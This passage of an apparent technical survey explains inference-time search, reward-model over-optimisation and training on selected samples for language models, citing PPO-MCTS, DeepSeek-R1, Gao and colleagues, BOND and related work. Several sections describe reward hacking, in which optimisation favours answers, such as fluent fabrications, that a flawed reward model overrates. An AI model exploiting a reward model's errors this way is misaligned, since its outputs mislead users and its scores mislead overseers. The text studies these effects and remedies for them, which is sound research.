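| Toxicity, average of the worst of 25 samples | 0.188 | 0.178 | 0.124 |
| Knowledge, accuracy of the answers | 58.7% | – | 59.1% |
| Chatbot, reward model score | 1.718 | – | 1.753 |

Sentiment and toxicity results improved a lot, while results on the knowledge task improved by less than half a point. For the chatbot, people preferred PPO-MCTS to PPO by 5 percentage points. When the target sentiment was positive, people found PPO-MCTS's continuations more positive than PPO's in 49% of comparisons and less positive in 27%. But they rated PPO's continuations more relevant to the prompt for both target sentiments, by 20 points when the target was negative. Some of the search's success seems to have come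 from continuations that drifted off topic.

Best-of-N made almost no difference in the table because the value network selected the final response. This is a weak baseline, since best-of-N normally uses the reward model. Liu and colleagues also tested best-of-N with the reward model for positive sentiment, along with several other alternatives. Perplexity measures how well another language model predicts the text, and lower values suggest more fluent writing.

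| Method, positive sentiment | Success rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-50, chosen by the reward model | 72.2% | 3.58 |
| Value network choosing one token at a time | 62.5% | 4.94 |
| PPO-MCTS with the reward model instead of the value network | 81.0% | 3.80 |
| PPO with nine times more training steps | 86.3% | 4.12 |
| PPO-MCTS | 86.7% | 3.42 |
| PPO with four times more training steps, plus MCTS | 96.2% | 3.72 |

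When the reward model chose the answer, best-of-50 scored 20 points higher than a single PPO sample, leaving PPO-MCTS about 15 points ahead of best-of-50. The two methods also use different amounts of computation. PPO-MCTS used 50 simulations per token, each running both the policy and the value network. Liu and colleagues estimate that PPO-MCTS takes about 2S times as long as generating a single answer, where S is the number of simulations per token, so it needs roughly twice the computation of best-of-50 before any savings from reusing the tree. Its simulations also run one after another, while best-of-50 can generate all its answers in parallel.

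The sampling settings also favoured the search. PPO-MCTS flattened the policy's probabilities inside the tree, which made the search more likely to try unusual tokens. With 10 simulations per token, this adjustment alone raised the success rate from 67.3% to 84.2%. The best-of-50 baseline used ordinary sampling and might have improved with more varied candidates, though perhaps its text would have been less fluent.

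Longer PPO training nearly matched the search's success rate, and it doesn't require extra computation for every answer. However, its text was less fluent, and combining extra training with search did better than either alone. PPO's reward came from a sentiment classifier, which is only a proxy for human judgement, and no humans evaluated the longer-trained policies.

The chatbot results depend heavily on both the scorer and the search. The average reward was 1.718 without search. Choosing one token at a time with the value network lowered it to 0.895, and replacing the value network with the reward model in PPO-MCTS lowered it slightly, to 1.700. Looking several tokens ahead and averaging over many visits seems to reduce the effect of individual errors in the value network.

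### DeepSeek-R1's failed attempt to train with tree search

AlphaGo's successors used search to train as well as to play. The search found better moves than the policy alone, training on those moves improved the policy and value networks, and the improved networks made the next search stronger. DeepSeek tried a similar loop while developing its reasoning model, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists it among its unsuccessful attempts.

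DeepSeek had the model divide its answers into tagged reasoning steps, then used MCTS with a pre-trained value model to search for solutions. It trained both the policy and the value model on the results and repeated the process. One problem as training scaled up was that there are far more possible texts than possible chess games. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each node in the tree, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions.

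The other problem was the value model. Its estimates guide every step of the search, so its errors affect the answers used to train the next version. DeepSeek found it hard to train a value model that was fine-grained enough, and the loop did not produce the steady improvement seen in AlphaGo.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives no accuracy or computation figures for these experiments, so it is hard to tell how close they came to working. It says that the failures do not prove the methods ineffective, and that MCTS can improve answers at inference if a good value model is already available. The negative result therefore applies to repeated training on search output and does not contradict the gains from PPO-MCTS.

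DeepSeek instead used GRPO with whole answers and let the model write long reasoning before its final answer. The trained model learned to check its work, backtrack and try other approaches within a single response. This partly replaces tree search and doesn't need a separate value model. The length of the reasoning also makes token-level MCTS less practical. DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of 2024 competition problems. At PPO-MCTS's rate of 50 simulations per token, that would take about 440,000 simulations.

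Sampling several answers still helps models that reason at length. DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME 2024 problems with a single answer and 86.7% with majority voting. At least one of 64 answers was correct for 90.0% of the problems.

### Later results with reasoning models

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a value model that does not need reasoning to be divided into steps. They took reasoning from four DeepSeek models, cut it at random points, and had the smallest of the four, with 1.5 billion parameters, finish each answer, which a program then checked. The value model learned to predict at each token of the continuation whether the answer would be correct, incorrect or unfinished at the length limit. The dataset contained 2.5 million of these continuations.

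The search works in blocks of 4,096 tokens. It keeps half as many partial answers as its budget allows, generates two continuations of each, and retains the one with the higher value. For larger budgets, it runs several independent searches so that the answers stay varied. A majority vote weighted by the value model then chooses the final answer. This vote worked much better than returning the answer with the highest value.

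The tests used four high-school mathematics competitions from 2024 and 2025. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 19.4% of the problems with a single answer. An ordinary majority vote over 256 answers solved 39.7%, and weighting the votes by the value model raised this to 43.2%. Guiding the search as well brought it to 45.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from writing many answers, and guidance during the reasoning added only 2.5 points. (The abstract gives the budget for the 45.7% result as 64 answers, but the results table gives 256.)

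The benefit was less consistent for larger models. Guided search beat an ordinary majority vote by 5.9 points with a 7-billion-parameter model, but by only 1.4 points with a 14-billion-parameter one. On AIME 2025, the 14-billion-parameter model did worse with guided search, solving 59.6% of the problems compared with 67.0% with voting. One possible reason is that the value model learned to predict how well the 1.5-billion-parameter model would finish each answer, so it may have rejected reasoning that the larger model could have completed.

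*DeepSearch* (2025) also uses tree search during training, adding it to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to explore solutions that ordinary rollouts miss. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model reached an average accuracy of 62.95% on mathematics benchmarks, with a reported 5.7-fold reduction in GPU hours. This weakens the case that tree search is impractical for training language models, but it does not settle whether the method would scale to a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

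The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) lists several other projects that trained models repeatedly on the results of MCTS to improve their general reasoning, so DeepSeek's experience is not universal. The survey also links the success of tree search to how reliably a system can verify its results, and notes diminishing returns in some settings.

### When guidance beats best-of-N

A simple example shows how accurate the scorer has to be. Suppose an answer has two halves, each with a 10% chance of being good, and succeeds only if both are good. A single answer succeeds 1% of the time. If a perfect check chooses the final answer, best-of-16 succeeds 14.9% of the time.

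Guided search can use the same amount of text as best-of-16 to write 16 first halves, keep one, and write 16 second halves for it. If the scorer always picks a good first half when there is one, the search succeeds 66.4% of the time. If the scorer picks at random, the search succeeds only 8.1% of the time, worse than best-of-16, because it usually keeps a bad first half. Guided search matches best-of-16 when the scorer picks a good first half about 18% of the time.

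If the scorer is large enough to double the computation, the fair comparison is with best-of-32, which succeeds 27.5% of the time. To match that, the scorer must pick a good first half about 34% of the time. For the same total computation, a small scorer that runs once per block therefore needs less accuracy to match best-of-N than a large one that runs at every token. Wang and colleagues' scorer added less than 1% to the computation, so a small gain in accuracy was enough to justify it.

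Their comparison of scorers also supports this condition. With their own value model, guided search did 2.5 points better than a weighted vote using the same model. With two existing 7-billion-parameter scorers trained to judge short reasoning steps, guidance added only 0.4 points. Voting also benefited from a better scorer, but guidance gained more because it relied on the scores before the answers were complete.

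Guidance helps most when complete good answers are rare but each of their parts is fairly common, and when mistakes show early. Best-of-N is safer when the outcome depends on the ending, or when several openings look equally promising, because it keeps every candidate until the end. For summaries and advice, the scorer must also predict human preferences from unfinished text. In Mudgal and colleagues' experiments, these predictions were not accurate enough for guidance to beat best-of-N on helpfulness and harmlessness with the same amount of sampling.

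## How search and resets fare when the reward model is wrong

Even a reward model that judges only finished answers misjudges some of them, and picking the highest-scoring answer favours those it has overrated. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

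Suppose the true reward of a policy's answers varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error of the same size. The highest-scoring of 64 answers then scores 3.3 on average, but its true reward averages only 1.7. On average, half of a high score is error, because the error varies as much as the true reward does. Choosing the answer with the highest true reward would have given an average of 2.3.

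*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that when true reward and error both follow normal distributions, the true reward always rises with the reward model's score. Errors of this kind reduce the benefit of extra samples but never make them harmful. The true reward falls only if the reward model makes a different kind of error, such as greatly overrating a few rare answers.

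Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a fluent fabrication with a true reward of −3, but the reward model scores it 8, well above almost any ordinary answer. The table adds these fabrications to the example.

| N | True reward without fabrications | Chance that a fabrication wins | True reward with fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.8% | 1.0 |
| 64 | 1.7 | 6% | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 63% | −1.1 |

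With 64 samples, the fabrications do little damage because the policy rarely generates one. With 1,000 samples, a fabrication usually gets the highest score, and the returned answer is worse than a single random sample, even though it scores higher than the answer returned with 64.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracking true reward with human judges would take a very large number of comparisons, so Gao and colleagues used the output of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgments. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, held back 10% for testing, and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy against a smaller reward model, using either best-of-N or PPO, and scored the results with the large one.

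The true reward rose and then fell under both methods. These curves fitted the results:

- Best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- PPO: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and R is the gain in true reward. The coefficient α sets how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation erodes the gain. Both coefficients differ between the two methods and between reward models. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

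The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, where the gain is 1.25. This point corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples according to best-of-N's KL formula. The gain would return to zero at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion samples to reach.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples. They then ran an experiment with up to 60,000 samples, and the formula predicted the results well. The PPO formula is less reliable near the start of training, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

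Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the policy could move further before its true reward fell. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher true reward, but true reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in using a large reward model as a substitute for human judgement. The large and small reward models were all GPT-3 models, so their scores may be correlated in ways that human judgements are not. If they all overrate confident answers, for example, the measured true reward would keep rising when people would judge the answers to be getting worse.

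Later studies confirm the rise and fall more clearly than they confirm the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines DPO and similar methods. The PPO formula fitted these methods' GPT-4 win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the same shape as the best-of-N curve, had a similar error. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), best-of-N accuracy on GSM8K word problems also rose and then fell as N grew.

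### Search and PPO at equal divergence and equal score

At the same KL divergence, PPO gained less than best-of-N in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but it also over-optimised less. With the best-of-N values above and invented PPO values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, best-of-N reaches its peak gain of 1.25 at 6.25 nats, where PPO has gained 1.04. PPO peaks at about 55 nats, with a gain of 1.48.

This doesn't mean that PPO resists over-optimisation better, because wording changes that affect neither reward also add to the divergence. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimised.

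The reward model's score is a better basis for comparison, because both methods optimise it. At equal scores, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO's true reward was lower at first but peaked higher than best-of-N's. Over-optimisation can therefore affect a trained policy as well as search, even if the policy generates no extra candidates at use.

Scores are comparable only when they come from the same reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) used each of three reward models to select the best of up to 405 answers, and took the true reward from a separate model. The standard Bradley-Terry reward model gave its selected answers the highest scores of the three, but those answers had the lowest true reward.

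Gao and colleagues also varied PPO's KL penalty, which was zero in their other experiments. The penalty let PPO reach a higher reward-model score at a given divergence, but not a higher true reward. In effect, adding the penalty was the same as stopping training earlier. They caution that this result could depend on PPO's other settings.

Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as it was under the policy. If the policy writes an answer that the reward model overrates once in a million attempts, best-of-64 returns it at most once in about 16,000 runs. PPO would probably never sample such an answer early in training, but if it did, repeated updates could make the answer common.

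### How more comparisons move the peak

Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on more comparisons led to higher true rewards, but they could not find a simple formula for the improvement. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one and tests it with more recent models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true reward. The researchers trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, then applied best-of-N to 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192.

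The peak true reward rose roughly in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M, so the returns to more data clearly diminish. Log M explained 99.0%, which is too close to 99.2% to tell which fits better. When Aouad and colleagues added realistic noise to the labels, log M fitted slightly better for the smallest model.

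Their theoretical model explains why the returns diminish so quickly. It treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. No policy can then gain more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the allowed KL divergence and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With p at 1%, 10,000 comparisons limit the gain to about 3.3σ. Using 1,000,000 comparisons raises the limit only to about 4.5σ.

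The formula also suggests how far to optimise. Increasing K stops helping once K exceeds the logarithm in the formula. Since best-of-N's divergence is roughly log N − 1, the useful N should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The formula doesn't give a starting value for N, however, because nobody knows p for a real dataset.

The theory explains the limit on the true reward better than it explains the fall in that reward. The proof that a policy can come close to the limit uses the best possible estimate of each answer's reward given the comparisons. High scores from such an estimate are correct on average, so optimising it further can't lower the expected true reward. Real reward models are not this well calibrated.

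Aouad and colleagues also compared best-of-N with the KL-regularised optimum, which they approximated by reweighting the 8,192 sampled answers to each prompt. The peak true reward depended on the amount of data in almost the same way for both. This supports the view that the reward model matters more than the optimisation method, but it isn't a test of PPO, because a policy in training keeps generating new answers, while reweighting is limited to the original samples. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and tests with human preferences to future work.

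### Why best-of-N gets worse as N grows

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* attributes the decline to the way best-of-N magnifies the reward model's errors on rare answers. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and one answer in 10,000 is worthless but the reward model gives it a perfect score. The model scores every other answer correctly, all below 1. Its root-mean-square error, ε, is then only 0.01. Best-of-100 returns a worthless answer about 1% of the time, but best-of-10,000 does so about 63% of the time.

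Ignoring constants, the paper proves that best-of-N falls short of a better policy by at most

C · log(1/ε)/N + ε√N

As N grows, the first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer, while the second grows because the sample is also more likely to contain one the reward model overrates. C measures coverage as the ratio of the better policy's probability for an answer to the SFT policy's, averaged over answers drawn from the better policy.

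Even with the best choice of N, the worst-case shortfall of best-of-N is proportional to ε^(2/3). The theoretical minimum for any method that samples answers and scores them is proportional to ε√C. If ε is 0.001 and C stays fixed, the factors that depend on ε are 0.01 and 0.001, so the shortfall of best-of-N could be about ten times the minimum.

Best-of-N can nearly match the minimum under a stricter coverage condition, which limits the largest ratio instead of the average. Suppose a better policy writes 99% of its answers twice as often as the SFT policy does, and the other 1% a thousand times as often. The average ratio is about 12, but the largest is 1,000. Best-of-N would need on the order of 1,000 samples to cover the rarest answers, and drawing that many would also magnify the reward model's errors.

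### Selecting more pessimistically

The paper's alternative, inference-time pessimism, gives high scores less influence. It aims to return each answer with probability

π₀(y|x) · max{0, (r(x, y) − λ)/β}

where r is the reward model's score and λ makes the probabilities sum to one. An answer's weight rises in a straight line with its score, whereas in the KL-regularised optimum it rises exponentially. The method first samples N answers and uses their scores to estimate λ. It then goes through the answers in turn, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

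For example, suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and β is 0.2. The weights average 1 when λ is 1/3, so they are 0, 0.33, 1.33 and 2.33. The method never returns the lowest-scoring answer and returns the other three with probabilities of about 8%, 33% and 58%, whereas best-of-4 would always return the highest-scoring one.

Under this rule, an answer with a perfect score of 1 would have a weight of only 3.33. With the same β, the KL-regularised optimum could make an answer up to 148 times as likely. The limit on the weight depends on β and the range of scores, so drawing more samples doesn't allow a rare error to dominate. With a suitable β, the method's shortfall matches the theoretical minimum, ε√C, and the method requires good coverage only on average. If C is very large, ε√C is too, so the guarantee is of little use.

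The ideal β depends on ε and C, which are usually unknown, so developers have to tune β. The method relies too much on the reward model if β is too small and returns too many mediocre answers if β is too large.

The experiments compared pessimism with best-of-8,192 for Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. The table gives the percentage increase in accuracy over a single answer, with reward models in order of size.

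| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3B | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| Armo-RM, 7B | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The only clear difference is on GSM8K with the smallest reward model, where best-of-N made the answers worse and pessimism left them about as good as before. The other differences are at most about 1.5 times the reported uncertainty of a single figure (about 1 point for GSM8K and 4 for MATH), so they could be due to chance. The comparison also favours pessimism, because it used the best β for each case but a fixed N for best-of-N.

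The paper suggests that pessimism helped little because these tasks grade every answer as either right or wrong. The best policy then spreads its probability over all the correct answers, which makes the average and largest coverage ratios equal. Pessimism might help more with summaries or advice, where answers vary in quality, but these tasks don't test that.

*From Curiosity to Caution* points out that an overly pessimistic rule can reject better answers that are only slightly unusual. The paper's own form of pessimism kept improving on GSM8K as N grew, while ordinary best-of-N declined.

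### Choosing N or softening the choice

A simpler remedy is to stop at the right N. Khalaf and colleagues developed an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds this N from a sample of answers with both reward-model scores and true rewards. The method therefore requires measuring the true reward of some answers first, and the best N may differ between prompts.

HedgeTune relies on a theorem that, as N grows, the true reward always rises, always falls, or changes direction exactly once. Khalaf and colleagues call this the "inevitability of reward hacking", but the theorem also allows the true reward to rise forever, or to fall and then rise.

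The theorem is also too strong as stated, for any bounded true reward. Suppose the only good answers are those that the reward model ranks between the 90th and 99th percentiles and those in the top 0.01%. Best-of-N returns a good answer about 9% of the time with one sample, 70% with 20, 10% with 1,000 and almost 100% with 100,000. Because the success rate rises, falls and then rises again, a search for a single peak could stop in the wrong place. The theorem holds if true reward rises and then falls just once as answers rank higher under the reward model, which is probably a common case.

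Soft best-of-N picks one of the N candidates at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ · score), where λ controls how strongly it favours high scores. At λ = 0 every candidate has the same chance, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N.

In the earlier example with fabrications, setting λ to 0.5 gives a fabrication a weight of about 55, compared with an average of 1.3 for an ordinary answer. With 1,000 samples, the method returns a fabrication only about 4% of the time. Softening the choice in this way raises the average true reward from −1.1 for ordinary best-of-1,000 to about 0.4, but ordinary best-of-64 achieves 1.4 with less computation. A larger λ would recover some of the lost reward, but the method would soon return fabrications more often. At λ = 1, if one of the 1,000 answers were a fabrication, the method would choose it about half the time.

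Khalaf and colleagues also propose best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of samples at random for each prompt. When the scores are evenly distributed, it comes within 0.007 nats of the KL-regularised optimum for the same average score. Developers could use it to try different KL penalties without training a policy for each. But it follows the reward model as closely as that optimum does, so it also needs a well-chosen setting to avoid over-optimisation.

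Search over partial answers is affected by errors in the value function as well as the reward model, and it selects many times within one answer. Choosing a good value for N, the number of complete answers to sample, does not limit those repeated selections.

### Resets with a faulty reward model

Resets change which answers the reward model scores during training, but they don't correct its errors. If a rollout starts halfway through a good human summary, only the second half can drift into text that the reward model scores wrongly. This may keep the answers seen in training closer to those the reward model was fitted on.

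Chang and colleagues also kept the usual KL penalty in DR-PO to guard against drift. The coverage conditions in their theorem serve the same purpose by limiting how much the policies in question can favour answers that the SFT policy rarely generates. One condition applies to complete answers because those are what people compared, so accurate scores on common prefixes would not be enough.

In the summarisation experiments, the resets were also only loosely linked to the reward model's training data, because the reward model was trained on a dataset of comparisons and the prefixes came from a separate dataset of human summaries. After training, the policy also has to write its own openings. DR-PO's final policy was about as far from the SFT policy as PPO's was, so the human prefixes did not keep it closer overall.

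Resets can even make the policy more likely to exploit a reward model's mistakes. Suppose the policy writes a certain opening once in 10,000 attempts, and half of its continuations from there are answers that the reward model overrates. Rollouts from the prompt would rarely reach these answers, but training with resets to that opening would reinforce them in every batch. Prefixes from the policy's own attempts protect against this even less than human-written ones, because they change as the policy drifts.

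DR-PO's experiments come closest to measuring over-optimisation with and without resets. DR-PO had a higher reward-model score and a higher GPT-4 win rate than PPO at a similar KL divergence, so there is no sign that its higher score came from errors in the reward model. But these figures cover only the end of training, so they don't show whether either policy's true reward had peaked, or which would fall first with more training. Gao and colleagues' design could answer this by training PPO and DR-PO against the same small reward model and scoring checkpoints of both with the large one.

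## Training the model to imitate its own search results

Developers can avoid repeating a search for every question by fine-tuning the model on the answers that search selected, so that it writes similar answers at the first attempt. This is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, or expert iteration when developers repeat it. Each round has three steps:

1. Sample N answers to each prompt from the current policy.
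2. Keep the answer that the reward model scores highest, or any that pass a check.
3. Fine-tune the policy on the kept answers, just as in supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations.

The next round starts with the new policy.

### What a round changes

Suppose a policy's answers to a prompt are poor 60% of the time, fair 30% and good 10%. Best-of-4 returns a poor answer only if all four samples are poor, which happens 13% of the time (0.6⁴). It returns a good answer if at least one sample is good, which happens 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). The table assumes that the reward model ranks the answers correctly and that fine-tuning reproduces the search results exactly.

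| Answer | Original policy | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 60% | 13.0% | 0.03% |
| Fair | 30% | 52.6% | 18.5% |
| Good | 10% | 34.4% | 81.5% |

Two rounds of best-of-4 have the same effect as one round of best-of-16.

If the policy writes an excellent answer only once in a million attempts, the training set will almost certainly not include it. Fine-tuning then tends to make that answer even rarer, because raising the probability of the answers in the training set lowers the total probability of all others. Only learning carried over from other prompts could make it more likely.

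When training keeps only answers that pass a check, problems the policy never solves drop out of the training data. *EmbodiedMind* (2026), which trains models for robots and similar agents, deliberately excludes these problems as too far beyond the model's current ability. Weaker models therefore collect less data. In *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains weather-reporting agents, 31.7% of a 4-billion-parameter model's attempts earned full credit, compared with 55.0% for a 27-billion-parameter model. *Zephyrus-R1* keeps at most two successful attempts per question, which stops easy questions from dominating the training set.

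When rewards are 0 or 1, the first update on the correct answers is a basic policy-gradient step, in which wrong answers have no effect. GRPO also lowers the probability of wrong answers, and it samples again from the improved policy instead of training on one batch for a whole round.

Discarding failed attempts can waste the useful steps in them. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, trained agents to fix software bugs. Training only on successful attempts improved the share of bugs fixed by 2.4%. Training on failed attempts as well, but excluding from the loss any steps a critic model judged wrong, improved it by 3.7%, to 32.2%.

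### Llama 2's rounds of sampling, followed by PPO

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta used this loop to train chat models with up to 70 billion parameters. Meta produced five successive versions, collecting new human comparisons every week and updating its reward models as the data grew. Up to the fourth version, it used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning. After that, it also ran PPO on the fine-tuned model before sampling again.

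Rejection sampling compared many answers to each prompt, all generated by the policy from the start of the round, while PPO generated one answer per prompt and kept updating the policy between batches. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated samples for rejection sampling. Meta fine-tuned the smaller models on its selected answers, which could include some that the smaller models would rarely write themselves.

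After the third version, Meta's reward models scored Llama 2-Chat above ChatGPT more than half the time on both helpfulness and safety. With GPT-4 as the judge, the latest version won more than 60% of the time. Human judges saw a smaller difference. On about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, the 70-billion-parameter model won 36% of the time and tied 31.5% of the time. Meta charts progress across versions but does not state how many points PPO added. Later versions also had more human comparisons and better reward models, so the earlier gains cannot all be credited to rejection sampling.

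The third version, trained only on samples from the second, became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training set. It reports that this solved the problem and considerably improved performance, but gives no figures.

### Selected samples in later training

Meta continued to select training answers this way for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company typically sampled 10 to 30 answers per prompt from its latest chat model and used a reward model to choose the best.

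Some developers still used the method in 2026. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a technical report on a model for physical-world agents, places it between two stages of reinforcement learning. The model from the first stage writes four answers to each question, and a check removes the incorrect ones. The developers then train a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the remaining answers and use it to start the second stage. They describe reinforcement learning as a resource-intensive way to produce reasoning at scale, and say that sampling from the trained model takes fewer resources to collect many examples. *RubricHub* (2026) also puts fine-tuning on selected answers before reinforcement learning, but several models write the candidates, so the policy can learn from answers it would be unlikely to write itself.

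The benefit seems to depend on how good the model already is. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested rejection-sampling fine-tuning followed by DPO. Using both steps raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 31.0% to 42.8%, while DPO alone raised it to 37.1%. A 27-billion-parameter model started at 79.0% and scored 79.6% after both steps and 78.8% after DPO alone. The number of preference pairs doesn't explain the smaller model's larger gain from using both steps, since skipping the first step left DPO with only 7% fewer pairs.

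Fine-tuning on accepted samples can also make a model worse. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter recommendation model that was fine-tuned on the first of eight samples to pass a check. Its score improved on the development data but fell from 0.237 to 0.211 on the test set. One possible reason is that an answer can pass the check despite poor reasoning, which the model then learns to copy.

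### The best-of-N distribution as a training target

Fine-tuning on selected samples is only one way to imitate best-of-N. Ignoring ties, best-of-N multiplies an answer's original probability by N·uᴺ⁻¹, where u is the answer's rank among the SFT policy's answers. The KL divergence of a new policy π from this distribution is therefore

KL(π ‖ best-of-N) = KL(π ‖ π₀) − (N − 1) · E[log u] − log N

Since log N is constant, minimising this divergence is the same as maximising

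E[log u] − KL(π ‖ π₀)/(N − 1)

This is the usual KL-regularised objective with log u as the reward and a penalty β of 1/(N − 1), which is about 0.14 for best-of-8. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) and *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) proposed training towards this target at about the same time.

The logarithm gives the policy a strong incentive to avoid bad answers, because moving an answer from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises the reward as much as moving it from the 50th to the 100th. Like best-of-N, the objective uses only the order of the scores. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that both properties make over-optimisation less likely. However, a fabricated answer that ranks first still gets the highest reward.

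Amini and colleagues optimise this objective with PPO and call the method variational best-of-N (vBoN). Before training, they sample answers from the SFT policy and use those answers' scores to estimate each new answer's rank. N then affects only the strength of the KL penalty, so a larger N requires no more samples. About 200 samples per prompt gave stable estimates, and even 32 led to competitive results.

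BOND also uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction, KL(best-of-N ‖ π), which fine-tuning on best-of-N samples minimises. This direction penalises the policy for missing answers that search would return, so a policy that cannot match the target exactly may spread its probability too widely. The direction used by vBoN penalises answers that search would rarely return, which can make the policy concentrate on too few answers. When Sessa and colleagues trained a summarisation model to imitate best-of-8, weighting both directions equally reduced both divergences. Fine-tuning on the selected samples alone produced answers that ranked noticeably lower. Amini and colleagues also found that such fine-tuning moved the policy too far for the reward it gained.

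### J-BOND against ordinary reinforcement learning

A large N requires many samples, so Sessa and colleagues' practical algorithm, J-BOND, repeatedly imitates best-of-2. Ten perfect rounds would equal best-of-1,024. It compares the policy with a slowly changing copy called the anchor, which starts as the SFT policy. Each update works as follows:

1. Sample one answer from the policy and two from the anchor.
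2. Fine-tune the policy on the better of the anchor's answers.
3. Give the policy's answer a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both of the anchor's answers, and 0 otherwise. Use this reward in a policy-gradient update with a penalty for moving away from the anchor.
4. Move the anchor's weights a small fraction of the way towards the policy's.

The value −log 16 makes this crude reward match log u, on average, for a median answer. A median answer loses to both samples a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −(log 16)/4, which equals log 0.5.

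Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm than PPO, on the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model. J-BOND achieved a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than REINFORCE did with any of four penalty strengths, from 0.001 to 1. J-BOND's moving anchor and extra penalty may explain some of this lead, because both improved the trade-off in separate tests of J-BOND. With J-BOND, developers don't have to choose a penalty strength in advance, but they still have to decide when to stop training because the divergence keeps rising. Google used J-BOND to train several released models, including Gemma 1.1.

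### How much of the search gain remains

Amini and colleagues compared vBoN with PPO, DPO and actual best-of-N. In the task of writing positive film reviews, they selected the runs for which no other fine-tuned model had both a higher reward and a lower KL divergence. vBoN produced half of these runs, whether they measured reward by win rate or by average score. PPO produced 4% by win rate and 33% by average score, while DPO produced 42% by win rate and 10% by average score. Best-of-N did better than all the trained policies.

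The order was similar for Reddit summaries, with a larger reward model as the judge. Best-of-100 had the highest win rates, and vBoN came closest. vBoN clearly beat PPO at low sampling temperatures, where the policy favours its most likely tokens, and did about as well as PPO at higher ones. For one post, the SFT policy's summary scored 3.08, PPO's 4.59, vBoN's 6.79 and best-of-100's 9.18. vBoN kept about 60% of the gain from search on that post, though the average could be quite different.

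The comparison with PPO may not have been fair. Amini and colleagues describe PPO's β of 0.05 as equivalent to N = 100, but their own conversion, N = 1/β + 1, gives N = 21. PPO's reward and vBoN's log-rank reward also have different scales, so neither value of N guarantees an equal penalty.

### Training a policy for use with best-of-N

A policy meant for use with best-of-N benefits from variety among its answers. Suppose strategy A solves 60% of problems, strategy B solves the other 40%, and the policy can't predict which strategy will work on a given problem. Always using A gives the best single-answer accuracy, 60%, but more samples do not help. Choosing between A and B at random lowers single-answer accuracy to 50%, but at least one of eight answers is correct 99.6% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours always using A, while training for best-of-8 with a reliable check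 favours choosing at random.

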